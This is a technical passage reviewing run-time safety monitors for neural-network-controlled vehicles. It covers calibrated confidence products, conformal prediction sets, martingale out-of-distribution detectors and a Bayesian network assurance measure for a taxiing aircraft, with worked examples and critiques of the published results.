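The second condition could fail in rain. If the monitor for A₂ responds to a wet runway, its output also provides information about the camera network's accuracy, and the combined confidence includes that information. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that the third condition is difficult to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

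An average error treats caution and overconfidence alike, although overconfidence is the dangerous one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also bound the largest overstatement. If the product of the two monitors' outputs is *x*, each output is at least *x*, because neither can exceed 1. Under the first two conditions, the probability that both assumptions hold is then at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), as long as *x* is larger than both errors.

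With perfectly calibrated monitors, this minimum is *x*². A product of 0.855 therefore guarantees only 0.731, the value the power product gives. The gap between *x* and *x*² is widest at *x* = 0.5, where the product could overstate the true probability by 0.25. If both monitors have an error of 0.05, the maximum overstatement rises to 0.30.

Any such limit for the assumptions also applies to safety, because the vehicle is safe whenever the assumptions hold. The average error needs an extra allowance for cases where the vehicle stays safe after an assumption fails, since low confidence then matches the failed assumption but not the safe outcome.

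### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method on two simulated vehicles with neural network controllers. Neither controller processes images, so the experiments do not address how to specify camera inputs.

The first vehicle is an underpowered car that must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another, and it must reach the top within 110 steps. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor errors were in the verified range, and the other checks whether the last six observations fit the model of the car's motion. The researchers sometimes made the hill steeper than the verified model allowed.

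In 2,002 runs, the product predicted success better than either monitor alone. Its average calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the individual monitors.

The other vehicle, based on a challenge problem from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, is an unmanned submarine that inspects a pipeline with sonar. It must stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. In each run it starts 12 to 22 m away, heading toward the pipe, and has to turn sharply before it gets too close. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin sticks and limits the turn.

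One monitor tracks whether the submarine's position and heading are in the verified range. It uses a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the true state and weights them by how well they fit the measurements. The other checks whether the last four observations fit the model, since a stuck fin may cause a mismatch. The table shows how well each method predicted safety during the first 20 seconds of 194 runs.

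| Method | Average calibration error | Largest overstatement | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and heading monitor alone | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Power product | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

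To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the outputs into ten confidence levels. The largest overstatement is the worst gap at any level, and a negative value means the method's confidence was too low at every level. The area under the curve is the probability that a moment before a safe outcome gets a higher confidence than a moment before an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

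For the submarine, the product's average calibration error is practically the same as the better monitor's. The product's main advantage is that it overstates safety less. Sequential Bayes is clearly the best at separating safe from unsafe moments, but its probabilities are less accurate than the product's.

The theoretical bounds are very loose. Given the monitors' measured errors, the formula allows the product to overstate the probability of the assumptions by up to 0.62 for the submarine and 0.50 for the car. The largest overstatements measured were 0.20 and 0.21, respectively. In these two cases, the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence that the method works.

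A simple lower bound on safety is useful only if violated assumptions usually lead to failure, as they did here. When an assumption was violated, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the submarine stayed safe only 6% of the time. If the assumptions were stricter than necessary, those percentages would be higher and the monitors would raise more needless alarms.

Ruchkin and colleagues then raised λ from 0.5 to 0.8 to make the monitors more cautious. For the submarine, the product no longer overstated safety at any confidence level, but its average calibration error almost tripled, from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overstatement barely changed, from 0.180 to 0.176. The model monitor had become more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was above 90%, the range in which an operator would most likely let the vehicle continue.

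They suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. The errors support that advice, because a measure that is off by 0.1 on average can show that a situation is getting worse but cannot confirm a failure limit such as one in 5,000.

### Monitors in a new environment

For these results, the researchers calibrated the monitors on a random half of the simulated data and tested them on the other half, so both halves have the same mix of starting positions and the same rate of stuck fins. Fins stuck in a third of the simulated missions. A real submarine's fins would presumably stick much less often, and this alone would change what the monitor's output means.

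Suppose a monitor calibrated on a 33% failure rate outputs a 50% probability that the fin works. Before any observations, the odds that the fin works were about 2 to 1, so the observations must have halved them. If fins really fail on 1% of missions, the prior odds are 99 to 1. Halving them leaves a 98% probability that the fin works, so the monitor would raise needless alarms.

The opposite case is more dangerous. If engineers calibrate the monitor where 1% of fins fail and then use it where 33% fail, an output of 98% corresponds to a true probability of only about 50%. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not catch this, because a stuck fin produces the same measurements in both places and only the failure rate has changed.

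## Bounding prediction errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

In conformal prediction, engineers choose how often a network's answer may be wrong, and software makes each answer broad enough to meet that rate. If a road sign could be read as either 50 or 60 km/h, the software outputs both. The method works with any network and doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it assumes that the images in operation resemble a set of held-out examples. A related method tests whether they still do.

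### From calibration scores to a set of labels

The usual version for neural networks is inductive conformal prediction. Engineers train the network on one part of their labeled data and keep the other part, the calibration set, for setting thresholds. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an image and a label fit together badly.
2. They compute this score for every calibration image with its correct label.
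3. In operation, software scores the new image with each possible label and converts each score to a p-value.
4. The software outputs every label whose p-value is above a chosen error level ε. These labels form the prediction set.

With *n* calibration scores, the p-value of a label is:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score + 1) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration images fitted their correct labels this badly. The table shows an invented example with 99 calibration scores.

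| Candidate label | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Entry | 41 | 0.42 | Kept | Kept |
| Stop | 7 | 0.08 | Kept | Dropped |
| Speed limit | 2 | 0.03 | Dropped | Dropped |

At the stricter error level of 0.05, two labels remain. At 0.10, only "No Entry" does.

The correct label's score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores. If they all come from the same source and no two are equal, the correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The set omits the correct label if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which happens only when its score is one of the five highest, so the probability of omitting it is 5%.

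The taxiing network outputs a distance instead of a label, so engineers can use the size of its error as the score. With 99 calibration images and ε = 0.05, they take the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m and the network outputs 0.5 m, the interval from −0.3 to 1.3 m contains the true cross-track error with at least 95% probability. Every image gets an interval of the same width unless engineers scale the errors first, for example by a Gaussian process's standard deviation.

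### An average over inputs

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent images from one fixed distribution meet this requirement, but calibration images from dry runways and a new image from a wet runway do not.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that experiments on recorded data can meet this condition automatically, because shuffling a data set makes it exchangeable. A good result on a shuffled recording therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the condition will hold at another airport.

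Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all inputs, and the rate can be lower for some kinds of input. Suppose that 90% of the images taken during landings show clear weather and 10% show rain. A method whose prediction sets omit the correct label for 2% of the clear images and 32% of the rainy ones still meets the guarantee, because its average miss rate is 5%.

*WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, notes that the average miss rate is also taken over random choices of calibration data. Engineers have only one calibration set, and its miss rate may be higher than the average. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, the long-run miss rate for a particular set usually lies between 1.7% and 10%. With 4,800 examples, the range shrinks to between 4.4% and 5.6%.

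Very low error levels need large calibration sets, because no p-value can be below 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. Pai's limit for missed signs is one in 5,000. With ε set to that limit, software with fewer than 4,999 calibration examples could never drop any label.

### A monitor for ambiguous predictions

*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses prediction sets for run-time monitoring. If the set contains one label, the vehicle uses it. If it contains several, the monitor rejects the prediction, raises an alarm and leaves the decision to a person. An empty set means no label is plausible, perhaps because the input is unlike the training data. The monitor reports this case separately so that the vehicle can respond differently.

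Scores based on raw images are slow to compute and not very informative, so the monitor first converts each input to an embedding, a short list of numbers. Boursinos and Koutsoukos train a network so that distances between embeddings reflect class. Their triplet network sees three inputs at a time: an anchor, another input of the same class and one of a different class. It minimizes this loss:

max(distance to same class − distance to different class + *m*, 0)

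The loss reaches zero once the input of the different class is farther from the anchor than the input of the same class by at least the margin *m*. Their other design, a siamese network, learns from pairs. It pulls inputs of the same class together and pushes inputs of different classes apart until they are at least *m* apart.

The monitor then uses one of three nonconformity scores:

- The number of the *k* nearest training examples that have a different label from the candidate.
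- The distance to the nearest training example with the candidate label, divided by the distance to the nearest example with any other label.
- The same ratio for centroids, the average embeddings of each class.

If the embedding of a sign is 1 unit from the centroid for "60 km/h" and 4 units from the next nearest centroid, "50 km/h", the third score is 0.25 for "60" and 4 for "50".

Engineers can take ε from the system's requirements or choose the smallest value at which no calibration input gets more than one label. In one example, the monitor received an image of a 60 km/h sign. With ε between 0.001 and 0.004, the label set contained 50, 60 and 80. The 80 dropped out at 0.004 and the 50 at 0.006, leaving only the correct label, 60.

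### Results on robots, voices and road signs

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested the monitor on three data sets. The first has 5,456 readings from the 24 ultrasound sensors of a robot that follows a wall and chooses between four movements. The second has 7,501 one-second recordings of five political leaders, to which the researchers added noise from sources such as dishwashers and running taps. The third has 26,640 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They held back 10% of each data set for testing and 18% for calibration.

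The table shows the results for the siamese network with the centroid score.

| Data | Chosen ε | Errors at the chosen ε | Errors at ε = 1% | Ambiguous sets at ε = 1% | Time per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 6.2% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 45.8% | 0.06 ms |
| Speakers | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 0.1 ms |
| Traffic signs | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.6 ms |

At the chosen ε, no test input in the table got more than one label. At a stricter error level, the robot would need help with almost half of its decisions. The monitor is easily fast enough. For traffic signs, the neighbor count took 654 ms and 8.9 GB of memory on the original images, but about 0.6 ms and 70 MB on embeddings.

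The embedding need not come from a specially trained network. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used the second-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier. They repeated this as a baseline in 2021, and the ordinary classifier did better on traffic signs than either new network. With the neighbor count and ε = 1%, only 0.1% of its sets were ambiguous, compared with 7.4% for the siamese network. Distance learning mainly helps the centroid score, where it cut the share of ambiguous sign predictions from 71.8% to 8.7%. The centroid score needs less memory than the neighbor count but isn't noticeably faster, so the ordinary classifier looks like the better choice for signs.

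The 2021 article's results contradict its introduction, which states that ε bounded the error rate in every case. With ε fixed at 1% or 2%, 22 of the 70 observed error rates exceed it. Small excesses are normal in a finite test, but the triplet network's error rate exceeded ε in all 12 results for speakers and signs, by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. These 12 results come from only two trained networks, so the pattern could still be due to chance. The researchers may also have used the calibration data to make choices during training, which would make the calibration scores too low. The article describes these data as being for "calibration and/or validation".

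The article also omits the 1s that the p-value formula normally adds to the numerator and denominator. With about 4,800 calibration images, this omission raises the true error rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, so it can't explain the excess.

### Errors without an alarm

A system designer needs to know how often the monitor accepts a wrong label, and ε doesn't give that figure. Boursinos and Koutsoukos write that ε defines the error rate of a single prediction, but the guarantee covers all inputs, including those the monitor rejects. With ε = 1%, the ordinary classifier and the centroid score gave ambiguous sets for 71.8% of traffic signs, and 0.9% of all sets lacked the correct label. If every error occurred among the other 28.2% of signs, the error rate for those signs would be 3.2%.

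Some errors, however, do no harm. An empty set counts as an error because it lacks the correct label, but the monitor flags it. The published tables don't separate empty sets from wrong single labels, so they give neither the full alarm rate nor the rate of unnoticed errors.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos also report from earlier work that the method does worse on sequences, because one frame may contain only part of the information needed for classification. They proposed querying the sensors again until a single label remains. But each new query is another chance for a wrong label to be the only one left, so an ε calibrated for one image no longer bounds the error rate of the final answer.

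### Betting against familiar images

Prediction sets lose their guarantee when the input distribution changes, so the vehicle also needs to detect such changes. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses p-values to test the input itself, without a label. A neural network computes the nonconformity score in one of two ways.

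One is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short description and reconstructs the image from it. It usually reconstructs familiar images well, so the score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The description is a probability distribution, so the software can draw several samples from it and get several p-values for one image.

The other is a one-class network, which learns to map all training images close to a single point. The score is the squared distance from that point. This network gives only one p-value per image, so the detector combines the p-values of the last *N* images.

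If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, according to a theorem that *Betting on Moments* (2026) calls fundamental to conformal prediction. A detector can test this by betting against it, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying the stake by *c* × *p*ᶜ⁻¹ for each new p-value, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1.

With *c* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 into 125. For evenly distributed p-values, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. To avoid having to choose *c*, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all its values:

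M = ∫₀¹ [ c × p₁ᶜ⁻¹ × c × p₂ᶜ⁻¹ × … × c × p_Nᶜ⁻¹ ] dc

A large *M* means that many p-values are small and that the images probably no longer resemble the training data. Ville's inequality, which *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes as the basis of such tests, limits false alarms. If a martingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a threshold λ is at most 1/λ. With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

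This martingale responds only to small p-values. A foggy image with few details may be easy to reconstruct, which gives it a high p-value and lowers *M*. Other bets, such as those on the moments of the p-values in *Betting on Moments*, could also respond to p-values that are too high.

### Ten samples from one image

Cai and Koutsoukos draw ten samples from each image to make the autoencoder's result more robust. They state that these samples are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent, but exchangeability doesn't imply independence. The samples may be exchangeable with one another, but they all come from the same image, while the calibration samples come from many. If a familiar image contains something hard to reconstruct, all ten samples will have high scores and small p-values.

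In the extreme case, all samples from an image have the same p-value. The table shows how many familiar images would then exceed a threshold of 100, calculated from the formula for *M*. Ville's inequality would limit this to at most 1%.

| Samples per image | Familiar images above the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 14% |

So the bound doesn't hold under repeated sampling. Real samples vary somewhat, so the actual rate should be lower than in the table, but it isn't guaranteed to stay below 1%. Even a valid bound would be weak here, because the detector starts a new martingale for every image, and at 20 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image means one false alarm every five seconds on average.

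The one-class version has a similar problem. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values of successive images may not be independent. They argue that the images in a short window differ mainly by random noise and so can be treated as exchangeable. But images that differ only by noise share a scene, just as the ten samples share an image.

The missing +1 terms in the p-value formula also matter more here, because an image that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero, which makes *M* infinite. With 2,040 calibration images, this would happen to about one familiar image in 2,000.

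*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) shows a valid way to use several samples. The method applies random transformations to an image, computes a score for each transformed version and adds the scores. It does the same for every calibration image, then calculates a single p-value from the sums. A hard image now counts only once, and the probability of a false detection is at most ε. Engineers could apply the same approach to the autoencoder by averaging the reconstruction error over ten samples for each calibration image and each new image.

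### Detection delays and false alarms

The experiments by Cai and Koutsoukos don't rely on Ville's inequality. For the autoencoder, they keep a running total *S*, which they update after each image:

new S = max(0, S + log M − δ)

The constant δ keeps the total near zero on familiar images, and the detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. The one-class version compares log *M* directly with a threshold. The researchers searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 images, apparently using the same simulations for which they report results.

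One test of the detectors used a simulated emergency braking system. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away, and a network estimates the distance from camera images. The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain gradually increased beyond 20. The rain affected only the images, not the car's braking.

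| Detector | False alarms | Missed runs | Average delay | Typical time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder, 5 samples | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 samples | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 samples | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| One-class network, 10 images | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| One-class network, 20 images | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

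A second setting of the autoencoder with 10 samples also had no false alarms, with an average delay of 0.97 s. The remaining settings had one or two false alarms in 108 runs.

In 0.93 seconds, a car at 95 km/h travels 25 m, a quarter of the distance to the obstacle. But the rain increases slowly in these runs, so it has usually reached only 22 to 29 when the alarm comes. In one run that Cai and Koutsoukos show, the network's distance error later reached almost 11 m and the car crashed.

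With 20 samples, the autoencoder takes 75 ms per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes one every 50 ms, although the paper states that both detectors are much faster than the camera. The one-class network is faster than the distance network it monitors, which takes about 4 ms.

There were no false alarms in 108 runs, but with a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still 2.7% per run. A run lasts about seven seconds, so the results are compatible with a false alarm as often as every four or five minutes.

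A later version does somewhat better on other kinds of change. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) makes the autoencoder's description of an image depend on the network's output, so the detector also responds to unusual outputs. It detected heavy rain and an obstacle vehicle twice the normal size in all 50 runs of each, with no false alarms.

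They then retrained the system without any images taken between 15 and 45 m from the obstacle and tested it at those distances. The detector missed 11 to 13 of 50 runs. When they weighted each pixel's reconstruction error by its influence on the network's output, the detector missed two or three. The weighting also increased false alarms from none to three or four in 50 ordinary runs.

The 2022 article also compares one sample per input with several. For handwritten digits of a kind missing from training, using several samples raised the area under the curve from 0.852 to 0.878 with one score and lowered it from 0.874 to 0.870 with another. Extra samples from the same image therefore add little information, as expected if their p-values are strongly dependent.

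Airport images were a harder case than rain. Koutsoukos's slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describe a test on images from Boeing, in which the detector had trained on airplanes and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. The area under the curve was about 0.85, so in roughly 15% of comparisons the detector scored an image with a person as more familiar than one without.

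### Unfamiliar images and correct answers

A novelty detector compares an image with the training data. It doesn't check the network's answer, and the two can disagree in both directions.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause harm. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on a simulated self-driving car, with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so stopping it would have been unnecessary in the other 36. They suggest further research on how to distinguish these cases using only the images. They don't report how many false alarms the detectors raised on roads without painted lines.

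A network can also fail on inputs that look familiar. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to identify gearbox faults from vibrations at low load. When they tested it at high load, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. The detector's area under the curve was at most 0.70 with either score, and only 0.58 with the reconstruction error, which is not much better than guessing. A vehicle that relied on this detector would often have trusted a classifier that was wrong about 40% of the time.

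Another example is a taxiing aircraft whose camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of a dry runway. Every image is familiar, but the aircraft is steering by old information. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) found that detectors that examine images one at a time did poorly on such recordings. Their detector examines short clips instead. It trains a network to recognize whether a clip has been reversed, shuffled or sped up, and uses the network's mistakes as the score. Reversing a frozen clip changes nothing, so the network can't recognize the reversal. CODiT combines several p-values from one clip using Fisher's method, which requires them to be independent, but p-values from the same clip generally aren't.

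Better scores can't remove this limitation completely. Every test of this kind uses only the nonconformity scores computed from the data, so it can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of those scores the same. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, calls such changes "cryptic".

### Allowing for a change in conditions

When engineers know how conditions have changed, they can adjust the p-values with weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples whose inputs are more common in operation than in the calibration set. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, not the correct answer for a given input.

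Suppose it rained in 10% of the conditions behind the calibration data, but it rains 40% of the time at the new airport. Each rainy example gets a weight of 4 (40% / 10%), and each dry one a weight of 2/3 (60% / 90%). Of 99 calibration examples, 90 are dry and nine are rainy. For one label of a new rainy image, seven calibration scores are at least as high, two from dry images and five from rainy ones. The ordinary p-value is 8/100, or 0.08. The weighted one is:

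(2 × 2/3 + 5 × 4 + 4) / (90 × 2/3 + 9 × 4 + 4) = 25.3 / 100 = 0.25

The last 4 in each sum is the weight of the new image. At ε = 0.10, the ordinary method drops the label, but the weighted method keeps it. The prediction sets become larger because poor scores are more common in rain, and it now rains more often.

*WATCH* builds martingales from such weighted p-values. The detector can then adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise alarms only for changes that the weights can't account for. This would suit an aircraft that moves to a rainier airport. Weighting can't correct for snow if the calibration data contains none, because there are no snow examples to weight.

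Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know how conditions have changed. It corrects the error level after each prediction:

new level = current level + γ × (ε − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss balances 19 successes, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5% even if the data aren't exchangeable. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) applies this idea to predictions of a vehicle's whole trajectory.

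The drawback is that the software must learn the correct answer after each prediction. A forecast of where a car will be in one second can soon be checked. The taxiing network's estimate of cross-track error can be checked only if another sensor measures the aircraft's true position, and an aircraft with such a sensor would have less need for the camera. The guarantee also still applies only to an average, now taken over time, so most of the misses could occur within a few minutes of fog.

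*The Premise Is the Problem* examines monitors whose scores come from a network that keeps learning in operation. Each update to the network changes the scores, so they can stop being exchangeable even when the environment stays the same. The taxiing network avoids this problem because its parameters are fixed.

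## Computing the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays near the centerline

Asaadi and colleagues (2020) model the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 m of the centerline. The model computes this probability as the aircraft taxies, both for the present moment and for the next two seconds. Conformal intervals and novelty detectors describe only a neural network's output and input, respectively. The safety claim concerns the aircraft's true position, which also depends on how the aircraft was already moving and how the controller steers, so the model combines these influences.

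### The variables and the links between them

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities, not artificial neurons. An arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram for every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next.

| Variable | Possible values | Known while taxiing? |
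| --- | --- | --- |
| True cross-track error | Nine intervals, with boundaries at ±0.28, ±0.85, ±1.43 and ±2 m and at the runway's edges | No |
| Neural network's estimate of cross-track error | Six intervals, with boundaries at 0, ±1 and ±2 m and at the runway's edges | Yes |
| Neural network's estimate of heading error | Three intervals, with boundaries at ±3° and ±20° | Yes |
| Camera image | Pixel values between 0 and 1 | Yes |
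| Outlier flag | 0 or 1 | Yes |

Fewer intervals make the model faster but less precise. Asaadi and colleagues based their choice on domain knowledge, the available data, and the need to keep the computation small.

All the arrows lead to the true cross-track error. They come from:

- The true cross-track error one step earlier, because the aircraft has inertia and can't jump sideways.
- The neural network's two estimates one step earlier, because the controller steers by them and so affects where the aircraft goes next.
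- The current image, because it shows where the centerline is.
- The outlier flag, because an image unlike the training data is poor evidence of the aircraft's position.

The Bayesian network therefore treats the neural network's estimate as a cause of steering and takes its evidence about position from the image itself. In the earlier example, the aircraft is 2.5 m off the centerline while the neural network outputs 0.5 m. If the Bayesian network infers the position correctly from the image, it assigns most of the probability to distances beyond 2 m. It can also predict that the aircraft will stay that far out for a while, because the steering correction is too small.

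The model has no variable for the true heading, although heading determines how fast the aircraft drifts. The taxiing example in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calculates the sideways speed as the forward speed times the sine of the true heading error. At the example's speed of 5 m/s, a 3° error moves the aircraft sideways at 0.26 m/s and a 20° error at 1.7 m/s. Even if the neural network's heading estimates were perfect, the Bayesian network would put both drifts in the same interval.

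### Where the probabilities come from

Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 images from their flight simulator, the neural network's estimates, and the true positions.

One table models the effects of inertia and steering. It has 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 rows, one for each combination of the previous true position and the previous estimates of cross-track error and heading error. Each row gives the probability that the aircraft will be in each of the nine position intervals at the next step. With 37,000 samples, the average row has about 230 examples, but an aircraft that mostly follows the centerline will produce far more examples for some rows than for others.

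The researchers fill in each row by counting outcomes in the simulations, starting from a uniform prior. Suppose the prior counts as one observation of each of the nine intervals. If a combination occurred 91 times and the aircraft moved to a given interval in 60 of those cases, that interval gets a probability of (60 + 1) / (91 + 9), or 61%. If the combination never occurred, every interval gets 1/9. The less data a combination has, the closer its row is to uniform. Asaadi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model's probabilities then reflect uncertainty about situations that its data did not cover.

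For the image, they first considered their 2019 Gaussian process, because combining the neural network's estimate with a distribution over its error gives a distribution over the true position. This required too much computation for images, so they used 280 decision trees instead. A decision tree sorts images by a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.6. Software chooses the tests that best separate the intervals, as measured by the Gini index, which is zero when a group contains only one interval. Each final group holds at least ten training images. If seven out of ten show the aircraft between 0.28 and 0.85 m to the right, the tree gives that interval a probability of 70%. The 280 trees together give one distribution for each image.

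This distribution can be wide for one image and narrow for the next. A Kalman filter, the traditional tool for estimating a vehicle's position, is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network with stricter assumptions. It assumes that sensor errors are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread at every reading. The neural network that almost always placed the aircraft inside the limit under an overcast sky would violate the assumption that errors average to zero.

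But decision trees assign every image to some group, however unfamiliar it is, so they can give a confident answer in fog. The table doesn't solve this, because it contains no images. If the neural network outputs 0.5 m in fog, the model uses the same row as for 0.5 m in sunshine. Only the outlier flag can make the model less certain because of the fog itself, so weaknesses in the novelty detector that sets the flag also weaken the measure.

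### One update and a forecast

The table below shows an update with invented numbers for an aircraft drifting to the right. In a real update, the motion column would come from the 162-row table and the image column from the decision trees. Asaadi and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the two distributions, so the example uses a common method. It multiplies the two probabilities for each interval, then divides each product by the sum of all nine. This method assumes that the motion and the image provide independent evidence and that all nine intervals are equally common overall.

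| True cross-track error | Motion | Image | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 2 m left | 1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1.43 to 2 m left | 1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 to 1.43 m left | 1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.28 to 0.85 m left | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Within 0.28 m | 5% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0.28 to 0.85 m right | 15% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 0.85 to 1.43 m right | 35% | 20% | 30.7% |
| 1.43 to 2 m right | 30% | 40% | 52.6% |
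| More than 2 m right | 10% | 20% | 8.8% |

The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven intervals within 2 m of the centerline, which is 91.2%. Asaadi and colleagues also compute the measure for a limit of 1.43 m, which their industrial partners wanted for integration with the aircraft. Only the five middle intervals fall within that limit, and their probabilities add up to 38.6%, so the aircraft is probably inside the 2 m limit but close to it.

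The software forecasts by applying the motion part of the model repeatedly without new images. Asaadi and colleagues use six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds. They based this duration on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit.

The next table continues the example with a simplified motion rule. In each step, the aircraft has a 15% chance of moving one interval to the right, a 5% chance of moving one interval to the left and an 80% chance of staying where it is. If a move would take the aircraft off the runway, it stays in its current interval.

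| Time ahead | Probability of being within 2 m | Probability of being beyond 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.33 s | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.66 s | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.99 s | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| 1.32 s | 67.7% | 32.3% |
| 1.65 s | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| 1.98 s | 60.6% | 39.4% |

### When to withdraw the claim

The claim that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centerline no longer holds once the probability of exceeding that limit reaches 0.3. In the example, the claim holds for the current time but not for the forecast 1.32 seconds ahead, so a system that acts on the forecast could respond before the aircraft crosses the limit.

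Asaadi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 using their partners' engineering judgment and cautious assumptions about how the aircraft behaves. A lower threshold would make the aircraft stop too often, and a higher one would increase the risk that it leaves the runway.

The researchers then translated the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The choice depends on the thresholds and on a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to run off the side of the runway from its current state. They planned to replace this with a more principled method from decision theory.

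Under this rule, the claim would hold even when the model is most uncertain. If all nine intervals have the same probability, the distribution contains no information about where the aircraft is, but the two intervals beyond the limit total only 2/9, or 22%, which is below 30%. This happens because the model divides the area near the centerline into seven narrow intervals and the rest of the runway into only two. On a runway 30 m wide, a distribution spread evenly over the pavement would put 87% of the probability beyond the limit.

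The outlier flag might not help much either. If the image in the example above were flagged and removed, only the motion column would remain, and the probability of exceeding the limit would rise only from 8.8% to 11%. A safer design would slow or stop the aircraft whenever the flag stays on, whatever the probability.

### Results by test environment

Asaadi and colleagues tested the rule in simulated conditions that neither the neural networks nor the Bayesian network had been trained on. They compared it with the original system, which treats the aircraft as inside the limit whenever the neural network's estimate is below 2 m.

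They report sensitivity and specificity, with being inside the limit as the positive result. Sensitivity is the share of cases inside the limit that a method correctly identifies, so low sensitivity means needless warnings. Specificity is the share of cases outside the limit that it correctly identifies, so low specificity means missed violations. In medical tests, the positive result is usually the problem.

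| Neural network trained on | Tested on | Original sensitivity | Original specificity | Bayesian network sensitivity | Bayesian network specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
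| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The largest improvement was under the overcast sky at 12:15 pm, where the Bayesian network missed 1% of violations instead of 99%. But it also wrongly withdrew the claim in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. At one decision every 0.33 seconds, that averages one needless warning every 1.7 seconds, although in practice the warnings would probably come in clusters.

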